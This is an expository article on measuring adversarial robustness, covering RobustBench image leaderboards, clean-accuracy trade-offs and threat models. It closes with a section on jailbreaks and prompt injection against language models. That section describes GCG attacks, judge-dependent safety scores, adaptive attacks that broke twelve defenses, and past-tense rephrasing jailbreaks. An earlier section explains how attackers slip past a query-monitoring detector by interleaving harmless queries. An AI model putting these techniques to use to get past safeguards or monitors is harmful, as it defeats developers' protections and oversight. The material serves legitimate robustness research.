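Even a perfect detector of altered pictures would not change what robust accuracy means. Only human raters can establish whether the pictures have lost their original class, so a program's ability to detect them easily does not show that they have.

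### Curves over all budgets

Instead of choosing one budget, researchers can measure accuracy at every budget. They use minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that fools the model. If *d*(*x*) is the size of that change for picture *x*, the robustness curve over *N* pictures is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of pictures with } d(x) > \varepsilon}{N}.$$

One run of a minimum-distance attack gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. An image the model misclassifies without any perturbation has a distance of zero, so the curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. Like any attack result, the curve is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

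An invented example shows how two models can swap ranks. Suppose that a test has ten pictures and that these are the smallest changes, in colour steps, that fool each model:

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Model B | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 20 |

Counting the pictures whose distance exceeds the budget gives the robust accuracy:

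| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 80% | 90% |
| 8/255 | 80% | 60% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 60% |

Model A wins easily at the leaderboard's budget but loses at the other two. Most of its distances are just above 8, which could happen if its designers tuned it only for that budget.

Scionis and colleagues summarize each curve by the area beneath it, which equals the average distance. The area is 8.2 steps for Model A and 11.4 for Model B. They compare each model with an imaginary one that does as well on each picture as the pool's best model for that picture. In the example, this imaginary model averages 11.9 steps. Model A reaches 69% of that average and Model B reaches 96%. They call this share the Defense Optimality Index.

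Real networks also change rank when they are scored over the whole ℓ2 curve instead of at one budget. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network by Wang and colleagues keeps 71.1% accuracy, and the one that Maini and colleagues trained against three norms keeps 58.9%. Over the whole curve, the network by Maini and colleagues scores slightly higher, with an index of 60.4% against 59.5%. The ℓ1-trained network by Jiang and colleagues moves from 14th place at the standard ℓ2 budget to third over the whole curve.

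The choice of budget matters much less on the ℓ∞ board. Apart from ties, ranking the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by their full ℓ∞ curves instead of by accuracy at 8/255 changes the order in only two ways. The network by Gowal and colleagues rises from third to first, and the next two networks trade places. For these models, using one ℓ∞ budget loses little information about robustness at other ℓ∞ budgets, far less than is lost by using only one norm.

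Scionis and colleagues emphasize larger changes in rank. Across a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. But that range includes budgets so small that the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, and others so large that the networks classify few attacked images correctly.

The index has a related weakness. It counts area until every network fails on every picture, so it rewards a model for keeping the original label even under changes large enough to turn the picture into something else. The index also depends on which networks are in the pool. Gradient masking can inflate it because all the attacks used to compute it rely on gradients.

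### Random changes instead of the worst one

Unlike robust accuracy, probabilistic robustness depends on how rare the harmful changes are. For a picture *x* with label *y*, it is the chance that the model still answers correctly after a random change,

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big],$$

where *f* gives the model's answer and δ is random noise within a chosen radius. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 models on this measure, across seven datasets. The table shows three of their ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.03 is close to the leaderboard's 8/255, and 0.12 is about four times as large.

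| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under noise, radius 0.03 | Under noise, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The ordinary network withstands almost all random changes to a picture, even at a size where an attacker can fool it on every picture. A high probabilistic score is therefore useful evidence that a network can handle noise from a camera, but not that it can resist an attacker.

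Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training brings probabilistic robustness "for free". The noise columns, however, leave out every picture that the network misclassifies without noise. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of accuracy under noise for the whole test set. At a radius of 0.03, the leaderboard's own budget, adversarial training lowers this estimate from about 93% to about 84%. At 0.12, it raises the estimate from about 45% to about 80%.

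## The accuracy lost on ordinary images

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at labelling pictures that nobody has altered. If the loss is large, a record robust accuracy can belong to a less useful classifier, and it's no longer true that the model lost nothing of equal worth in exchange for the gain. The clean-accuracy gap measures this loss:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = a_{\text{robust}} - a_{\text{ordinary}}$$

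$a_{\text{robust}}$ is the clean accuracy of the robust model, and $a_{\text{ordinary}}$ is that of a model trained without adversarial examples. A negative gap means the robust model makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

RobustBench lists clean accuracy in every row, but readers can still miss how much of it robust models lose. The only ordinary model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, in last place, has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, well below what ordinary training can achieve. The top entry, at 93.68%, is only 1.10 points behind that model but 5.82 points behind the best published ordinary model, which reaches 99.50%.

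Robust accuracy is calculated as if every picture had been attacked, so sorting by it also gives clean accuracy little influence on rank. The 17th entry labels 88.54% of clean pictures correctly and the 18th labels 93.69%, so the 18th makes just over half as many mistakes on them. It ranks lower because it gets 31 fewer pictures right under attack.

### The gap across 186 models

In *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, Bunzel calculated the gap for all 186 robust models on the four attack boards. The ordinary accuracies came mostly from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. Bunzel compared each robust model with the best ordinary model, the median one and the median of the top ten, with and without models marked as using extra data. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model from the robust model's year of publication or earlier, and with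 an ordinary model of matching architecture.

| Board | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Best ordinary model | Mean gap to best | Mean gap to median | Mean gap to matched architecture | Direct matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 87.49% | 99.50% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.79% | 99.50% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 66.61% | 96.08% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
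| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 73.12% | 91.00% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

No robust model on any leaderboard is as accurate on clean images as the best ordinary model. Matching models by year barely changes the averages, because ordinary models had already reached 99.50% on CIFAR-10 by 2020.

Adversarial training explains only part of the gap to the best model, because the ImageNet leader, CoCa (91.00%), learned from large collections of pictures and text outside ImageNet. Excluding models that the website labels as using extra data should remove this advantage, but the best remaining score is also 91.00%, so the labels are probably unreliable.

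Comparing models of the same architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. For 90 models, Bunzel found a direct match, a published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture. Another 94 have only a proxy match, a related architecture whose ordinary accuracy is known. For instance, Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, so he used the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network of the full size might well do better, which would make the true gap larger.

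On CIFAR-100 the proxy matches appear to contain an error. Bunzel lists the board's top model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies that the proxy scored 95.34%. That is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The board's largest matched gap, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same error, because adding it to the 60.86% clean accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 on the board also gives 95.34%. The direct matches are therefore a better guide for CIFAR-100, although there are only ten of them. Across the four boards, the average loss in clean accuracy among direct matches is about 4 to 14 points.

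Other errors matter less. The claim in one figure caption that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy contradicts the paper's own tables. Bunzel also names a MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model based on its uncorrected score, but that network's clean accuracy is almost the same as the actual leader's.

The averages include many old models. The ten most robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 points on average, about half the average gap for the whole board. Progress has been slower on the harder datasets, where the ten most robust models trail by 21.21 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

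### Whether the loss is unavoidable

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarizes two common explanations for the trade-off. The first is a mathematical argument that accuracy and robustness conflict for some kinds of data, whatever the training method. The second is that some features of a picture help to predict its class but change under tiny perturbations. A network that relies on these features is accurate but easy to fool, and one that learns to ignore them loses useful information.

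Neither explanation shows how much accuracy a robust classifier has to lose on real pictures. The distances that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images are large enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at 8/255.

The leaderboard entries suggest that much of the loss depends on the training data. The 2019 TRADES entry had robust accuracy nine points higher than the network of Mądry and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.92% compared with 87.14%. When Gowal, Qin and colleagues added extra real images to the training data of a WideResNet-70-16, its clean accuracy rose from 85.29% to 91.10%, and its robust accuracy also rose.

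Croce and colleagues reported in 2021 that one robust model under the ℓ2 budget was more accurate on clean images than the leaderboard's ordinary model, at 95.74% compared with 94.78%. Its accuracy under attack was 82.32%. The robust model had an advantage in this comparison because it was a larger network trained on extra data.

### Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier

Two entries on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board reduce the gap by running an ordinary classifier alongside a robust one. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the probabilities that the two classifiers give to each class *i*:

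$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

The ordinary classifier gives class $i$ probability $g_i$, the robust one gives it $h_i$, and α is the weight on the robust classifier. When an attack makes the ordinary classifier completely certain of a wrong class, the combination still answers correctly if the robust classifier's top class is correct and its probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With α = 0.8, that margin is 0.25.

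A combined classifier can weight the robust classifier's probabilities by 0.8 and the ordinary one's by 0.2. For an altered picture of a frog, the robust classifier might give "frog" 0.60 and "cat" 0.25, while the ordinary one gives "cat" 1. The combined probabilities are 0.48 for "frog" and 0.40 for "cat", so the attack fails. For an unaltered picture of a frog, the robust classifier might be wrong, giving "cat" 0.40 and "frog" 0.35. If the ordinary classifier gives "frog" 0.99, the combined probabilities are about 0.48 for "frog" and 0.32 for "cat", which corrects the mistake.

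The method works only if the robust classifier is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues measured this on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The margin between its top two classes averaged 0.77 when it was right under AutoAttack, but only 0.43 when it was wrong on clean images. The ordinary network lacked this property, and its margin averaged 0.99 when it was wrong under attack.

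Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that sets α separately for each picture. This network takes internal features of both classifiers as input and is trained on clean and attacked pictures, including some designed to make it rely on the ordinary classifier.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes the third network. It turns the ordinary classifier's output into an all-or-nothing vote for its top class. It also transforms the robust classifier's scores, using a formula with three adjustable parameters, to widen the gap between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Neither classifier needs retraining.

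| Classifier | CIFAR-10: clean / under attack | CIFAR-100: clean / under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier in both methods | 98.50% / 0.00% | 91.38% / 0.00% |
| Robust classifier by Wang and colleagues | 93.25% / 70.69% | 75.22% / 42.67% |
| Robust classifier by Peng and colleagues | 93.27% / 71.07% | – |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% / 68.06% | 85.21% / 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% / 69.71% | 83.08% / 41.80% |

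Adaptive smoothing uses the network by Wang and colleagues on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MixedNUTS uses the network by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-100, where it gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points under attack. On CIFAR-10, it uses the network by Peng and colleagues, removes more than a quarter of the robust classifier's errors on clean images, and loses 1.36 points under attack. MixedNUTS needs about 25% more computation per image than the robust classifier alone.

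Both methods rank below the networks they build on, so a designer who cares about rank has no reason to make this exchange. On the CIFAR-10 board, MixedNUTS is sixth and its robust component is fourth, while adaptive smoothing is eighth and its component is fifth.

Both methods also need careful testing. The all-or-nothing vote in MixedNUTS has no useful gradient, and the transformation of the scores can also weaken the gradient. Bai and colleagues therefore attacked the CIFAR-100 version through a smoother substitute. Accuracy was 41.80% when the substitute bypassed most of the transformation and 42.97% when it did not.

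The network that sets α in adaptive smoothing resists mainly the kinds of attack it trained on. In a test with smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the combined classifier had 40.02% accuracy under AutoAttack when that network trained on PGD alone, and 42.78% when it trained on AutoAttack's own gradient-based attacks. The robust classifier alone had 53.09%, so the trade-off between robust and ordinary accuracy was much less favourable than in the leaderboard entry.

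### How common attacks have to be

Whether the lost accuracy is worth it depends partly on how often attacks occur. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) points out that most papers on attacks and defenses assume that either all inputs are adversarial or none are. If a share *q* of pictures comes from an attacker, a model with clean accuracy *a* and robust accuracy *r* has the error rate

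$$(1-q)(1-a) + q(1-r).$$

If the ordinary model scores zero under attack, the two models make equally many errors when

$$q^* = \frac{a_{\text{ordinary}} - a_{\text{robust}}}{(a_{\text{ordinary}} - a_{\text{robust}}) + r_{\text{robust}}}.$$

The top CIFAR-10 entry makes fewer errors than the ordinary model on the same leaderboard once attackers supply more than 1.10/(1.10 + 73.71) of the images, which is about 1.5%, or one in 68.

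The result against an ordinary model with 99.5% clean accuracy is 5.82/(5.82 + 73.71), or about 7.3% (one picture in 14). This assumes that the stronger ordinary model also scores zero under attack, which is reasonable because the 98.50% classifier in MixedNUTS did. The table shows the expected errors per 10,000 pictures.

| Share of pictures attacked | Top robust entry | Ordinary model, 94.78% | Ordinary model, 99.5% |
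|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 632 | 522 | 50 |
| 1% | 652 | 617 | 150 |
| 2% | 672 | 712 | 249 |
| 5% | 732 | 996 | 548 |
| 10% | 832 | 1,470 | 1,045 |

By the same arithmetic, MixedNUTS is a better choice than the top entry in most settings. It is 1.51 points more accurate on clean pictures and 4.00 points less accurate under attack, so it makes fewer errors unless attackers supply more than about 27% of the pictures.

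These thresholds weight all errors equally. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an accidental one, the 7.3% threshold falls to about 0.8%. An attacker who ignores the norm budget would fool the robust model more often, which would raise the threshold. The share of attacks may also change with the defense, because attackers can give up or try something else when an attack stops working. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* therefore treats the problem as a game between a rational defender and a rational attacker.

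### Confidence, fairness and privacy

Adversarial training can change properties other than accuracy. In 2021, Croce and colleagues used their model collection to examine several of these, mostly on CIFAR-10. Their analysis predates the ten entries that now lead the ℓ∞ board, so the figures may not hold for the newest networks.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Most of the ℓ∞-trained models were underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points for the robust models, with a maximum of 70, and 4 for the ordinary model. Dividing each model's scores by one well-chosen constant removed much of the difference without changing any answers. Most ℓ2-trained models were also underconfident, though one was better calibrated than the ordinary model even without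 this correction.

Croce and colleagues also tested whether a model's low confidence could identify pictures outside the ten classes, such as house numbers and textures. The ℓ∞-trained models were worse at this than the ordinary model, and extra training data did not help them the way it helped ordinary training. The ℓ2-trained models did about as well as the ordinary one.

Robust accuracy also varied widely between classes. It was especially low for deer under ℓ∞ attacks, but not under ℓ2 attacks. Croce and colleagues found that the differences between classes shrank as overall robust accuracy rose. But they measured those differences as the standard deviation divided by the average, a ratio that falls if the average rises and the spread stays the same. Comparing models of similar robustness is more informative. Among those with about 57% robust accuracy, a training method called MART produced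 noticeably larger differences than other methods did.

Croce and colleagues tested privacy by trying to infer from a model's confidence whether a picture had been in its training set. Some robust models leaked more than the ordinary model and others less, with no strong link to robust accuracy. The leakage depended mainly on how much better a model did on its training pictures than on new ones, so training methods that reduce overfitting should also reduce leakage.

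## Whether a higher score is progress in security, reliability or understanding

A real rise in robust accuracy may not be the progress someone hoped for, because people study robustness for different reasons. Carlini and colleagues gave three in 2019. Some researchers want to stop an attacker. Others want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, even if nobody attacks it. Still others use robustness to measure how close machine learning is to human abilities, since a network that outperforms people on ordinary pictures may do no better than random guessing when attacked.

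The right test for a defense depends on the purpose of testing it. Protecting a spam filter from attackers who can't see the model requires a different test from finding the worst mistake a self-driving car's vision system could make. RobustBench gives every entry the same test, so its scores may serve one purpose well and another badly.

### Stopping an attacker

Security engineers demand much lower failure rates than any leaderboard entry achieves. In a talk called *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini used a comparison by Evans of the attack success rates that different fields accept:

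| Field | Success rate of attacks on a good design | Success rate that counts as a break |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³², about 1 in 4 billion | 2⁻²⁰, about 1 in a million |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹, or half the time | 2⁰, or every time |

In machine learning, a defense can be considered good even if attacks succeed half the time. Cryptographers use a stricter standard and call a cipher broken if an attack works twice as often as it should, even if it would still practically never work.

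The record network on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard fails on 26.29% of the test images, compared with 55.96% for the 2018 entry by Mądry and colleagues. Six years of work therefore roughly halved the failure rate. Systems engineers already consider a design broken at a failure rate of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million, and reaching that rate would take about 18 more halvings.

Even if a network classified all 10,000 test images correctly under a perfect attack, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, so the leaderboard couldn't confirm a lower rate.

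The cryptographic figure is the chance that an attack succeeds at all, while the leaderboard figure counts the pictures on which an attack succeeds. But an attacker who can choose the picture has an even better chance of success than the leaderboard figure suggests. With ten random test pictures to try, the attacker would fail on all of them only about 5% of the time.

In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini again compared the field with cryptography. Cryptographers had a nearly perfect cipher, AES, in less than six years. After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. Carlini argued that the difficulty of building defenses can't fully explain this.

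The earlier talk suggests another part of it by describing the field as "crypto pre-Shannon". Claude Shannon gave cryptography a mathematical definition of secrecy in the 1940s. Nobody has a comparable definition of which changes leave a picture's content intact, and the norm budget is only a rough substitute.

### A bare model and a whole system

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the usual test is also too harsh. A company that runs a classifier can log and limit queries and block suspicious users, but the standard threat model lets the attacker study the model with none of these protections. A defense then has to be almost perfect by itself, while reviewers seldom ask whether an attack would work in practice.

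Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a published attack on a system that detects improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has full access to the detection model and knows much of the hospital's access log. They calculate that 30% of one week's log is 24,749 entries, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. They also cite a study of real phishing pages, whose makers blurred or cropped images and misspelled words but used none of the published adversarial attacks.

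To show what monitoring can add, they attacked two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one with adversarial training and one without. A detector called Blacklight compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if two were nearly alike, because attacks usually submit many slightly different versions of one picture. To win, the attacker had to cause a mistake before the alarm. Without a detector, the attacker won all 100 trials against each network. With it, the number of wins fell sharply:

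| Network | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41 | 24 |
| Adversarial training | 7 | 13 |

The Blacklight detector raised no false alarms on 10,000 unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures. Combining monitoring with adversarial training worked better than monitoring alone because adversarial training forces an attacker to make more queries, which gives the detector more chances to catch the attack. Robustness that wouldn't stop a determined attacker may therefore still be useful as one layer of a system.

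The experiment is weaker evidence for monitoring than it first appears. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could run PGD on a private copy and submit only the finished picture, so the Square Attack results are more relevant to a monitored service. Attackers can also hide among harmless queries. With 35 rounds of ordinary pictures between attack rounds, Square Attack succeeded in 23 trials instead of 13, and Eykholt and colleagues report almost complete success with longer gaps. The extra queries take the attacker time and may cost money.

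The 100 wins without a detector are also consistent with the leaderboard. The adversarially trained network kept 51.59% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so the repeated rounds probably changed some images by more than 8/255.

In the 2022 talk, Carlini presented a similar defense from 2019 that he had helped design, and said he didn't believe it worked. But he too wanted more attacks and defenses on practical systems, where he thought the field still had a chance of success.

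Eykholt and colleagues blame the harsh standard for a shortage of defense research. At two leading security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on attacks that make models misclassify inputs and only 4 on defenses. They also describe reviewers who rejected defenses on suspicion of gradient masking without proposing an attack. But reviewers may not have caused the imbalance, since working defenses may be harder to find than attacks. Their suspicion was reasonable in 2020, when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined.

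Carlini and colleagues had already answered part of the criticism in 2019. They accepted that small-norm changes poorly match real threats, but argued that a model that fails against such changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. This is convincing for attackers who have more freedom to change the input, like those Gilmer and colleagues describe, but less so for attackers who know little about the model and have to query it while being monitored. Many real attackers have both more freedom and less knowledge than the leaderboard's threat model specifies.

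A low score shows that a system's owner shouldn't rely on the model alone, though other protections may still keep attackers out. Raising the score removes one weakness, and the highest-scoring model so far is free of it on about three-quarters of the test pictures.

### Knowing the worst case

Reliability researchers can use an attacker to search for harmful changes to an input. If a determined adversary can't find one within some range, then accidental changes in that range should be harmless too. For this purpose, the norm budget has to cover the changes the system will meet, even though a real attacker would ignore it. The budget may cover mild camera noise, but it doesn't cover fog or a tilted camera.

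The score is also an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. An engineer who has to promise that a system will not fail needs a lower bound, which a certificate provides.

Certified robustness on ImageNet was the result that most surprised Carlini in 2022. His slides compare six years of work on training robust networks with a single diffusion model. Attack leaderboards are poorly suited to measuring this kind of progress, because they rank models by upper bounds on robust accuracy and exclude the randomized classifiers that some proofs rely on.

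The attack score also does not measure how often the worst case occurs, as the undefended network in *PRBench* showed. For a system that no one attacks, the corruption boards and a test of rare but plausible conditions may be more informative. Robust accuracy is the better guide if even a very rare failure would be unacceptable, as long as the failure comes from a small change to the pixels.

### Learning why networks fail

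In the 2019 keynote *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini proposed measuring progress "by how much we learn; not by how much robustness we gain."

On this view, a broken defense can count as progress if the field learns something from it. Carlini reviewed several years of broken defenses and named a lesson from each round, including gradient masking, the importance of the attack's objective, and the transfer of adversarial examples between models. For 2019 he put a question mark in place of a lesson. Breaking another defense with an old attack teaches little, and he thought the field had learned less than he had hoped.

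A ranking reflects gains in robustness but not explanations of them, so a designer who adds a million training images and gains two points will rank above one who discovers why a method works and gains one. The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, would have been just as informative if their largest network had ranked second.

The leaderboard's collection of models is more useful for understanding than its ranking, because researchers can test a theory on many networks without training them. Salvatore and colleagues did this when they measured the variety of images that a network assigns to one class, in order to test an explanation of adversarial examples. Starting from random noise, they changed an image step by step until the network was more than 90% sure that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this from many starting points and measured how many directions the resulting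 images spread in:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along direction *j*. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, *d* is exactly 3.

If the region of images that a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, a picture of a truck is likely to be close to that region, and a small change is enough to move it inside. In a simplified geometric model, the expected squared distance from a random image to such a region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rose from a few to all 3,072. The theory therefore predicts that more robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions that are farther from a random image.

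Both predictions held across the networks taken from RobustBench. The most robust ones had a dimension of about 250, less than a tenth of the undefended network's. The network by Peng and colleagues turned noise into recognizable images of horses, dogs and deer. The regions for those three classes had between 80 and 140 dimensions, while most images from higher-dimensional regions still looked like noise.

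These results fit the theory but don't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Nearly all the robust networks used some form of adversarial training, which might affect both dimension and robustness. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach. They are typically 60% to 70% confident on real pictures that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. The threshold therefore picks out unusually extreme images for the robust networks, which could explain part of the difference. A stronger test would train networks to have smaller regions and then check whether they became more robust.

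Croce and colleagues also used the collection to study how adversarial examples transfer between networks. Examples made on ordinary networks transferred well to both ordinary and robust networks, while those made on robust networks transferred well to other robust networks but poorly to ordinary ones. This pattern would have been easy to miss in a comparison of two or three models.

The score is a less convincing measure of progress toward human abilities. The best networks' regions are much closer to those of real pictures than the undefended network's are. But when Reznik and colleagues compared robust networks with people, a higher score did not mean closer agreement.

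### The dispute over language models

Much of the research on attacks has since moved to language models. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to produce something its developer wanted it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field is repeating its earlier failure under worse conditions. Their team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped to break the thirteen image defenses. They point out that even robustness to small perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade. The new problems are harder to define, harder to solve and harder to evaluate:

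| | Image leaderboard | Typical language-model test |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | A harmful answer, often as judged by another model |
| Limit on the attacker | A norm budget | Usually none |
| Strongest attacks | Automatic, guided by gradients | Often written by people |
| Size of the test | 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 | Commonly 100 to 500 prompts |
| Access to the model | Complete | Often only through a company's service |

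Image researchers had to require that an attacked picture stay close to the original, because an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog has achieved nothing. Attacks on language models have no original input to stay close to, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types. Under some threat models, the attacker can also retrain the model. Gradients are less useful for text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount.

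The test sizes in the table come from Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They say that precise threat models, such as the 8/255 budget, made results on images more reliable and easier to compare, and that public leaderboards helped researchers track progress. Tests of language models lack shared standards like these, and Beyer and colleagues measured how much difference this makes.

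Small test sets are one source of error. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, its true success rate could plausibly be between 41.7% and 58.3%. With 10,000 images, the uncertainty is about one percentage point either way.

Minor details of the software also affect the results. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automatic attack that searches for a string of text to add to a request, against one version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of the requests, depending on choices such as the prompt format and the model's numerical precision. It succeeded on 47% when there was no system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

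The choice of judge can change whether one model appears safer than another. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. By their estimate from the published chart, an automatic judge had rated 87.5% of o1's answers safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Human judges put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

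The two position papers agree that the image problem is largely unsolved and that poor evaluation is to blame for much of the lost time, and both call for research on questions that can be measured. Rando and colleagues say the norm budget let people compare methods, and they recommend similarly well-defined problems for scientific work on language models. They make an exception for research that exposes real and immediate dangers, which can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm exactly.

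Beyer et al. and Rando et al. differ on how much standardization can fix. Beyer et al. mostly describe noise and bias that better practice would reduce, and they recommend larger datasets, consistent attack budgets, documented software and several judges with human checks. Rando et al. see a deeper problem, because a standard test needs an agreed definition of failure, limits on the attacker and a strong attack. They say a standard toy problem for prompt injection is "inherently difficult" to create. They also warn that newer models may resist most attacks without being much safer against the best ones.

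The title of Rando and colleagues' paper claims more than the paper's argument supports. If researchers can't measure robustness properly, they can't tell that it hasn't improved either. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that there may have been progress against average attacks.

Croce and colleagues hoped in 2021 that the structure of RobustBench would carry over to other fields. Five of its eight creators later helped build JailbreakBench, which includes a public leaderboard of attacks and defenses for language models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports its first results, which illustrate the difficulty of applying that structure to language models. To test defenses, the team made attacks against an undefended model and reused them on the same model with a defense added. Carlini had criticized DEEPSEC for the same design, because such attacks aren't tailored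 to the defense. One well-known jailbreak text worked on the Vicuna model but failed on every request to Llama 2 and the GPT models. OpenAI had probably patched its models against it. A fixed text is much easier to block than a fixed search method like AutoAttack, which makes new adversarial examples for every model.

Tailored attacks still make a large difference. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of twelve language-model defenses withstood strong attackers who adapted to them. RobustBench could rely mostly on a fixed attack because gradients make a strong automatic search possible and because its rules exclude models that defeat such a search. A language-model leaderboard without a comparable attack would rank defenses by scores that may all be far too high.

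Better standards can still remove errors unrelated to the attacker, and that work is under way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) builds on earlier versions that introduced a paired evaluation method, a classification of jailbreaks and rules for selecting attacks. It acknowledges that methodological choices outside the attacks could still influence results.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues propose restoring the missing conditions by making the task smaller. A test could check only whether a model uses slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. Or developers could train a model to reveal a key only after a particular hidden input. Everyone would then know that a successful attack exists, so a failed search would show a weakness in the attack. They also want community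 leaderboards, partly because the computation needed to attack large models may discourage outsiders from rechecking published defenses.

Such tests would share the norm budget's strengths and its weakness. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that success on a simplified task can create false confidence. They cite work in which people got most leading models to answer harmful requests just by rephrasing the requests in the past tense, a trick that automatic attacks had not found.
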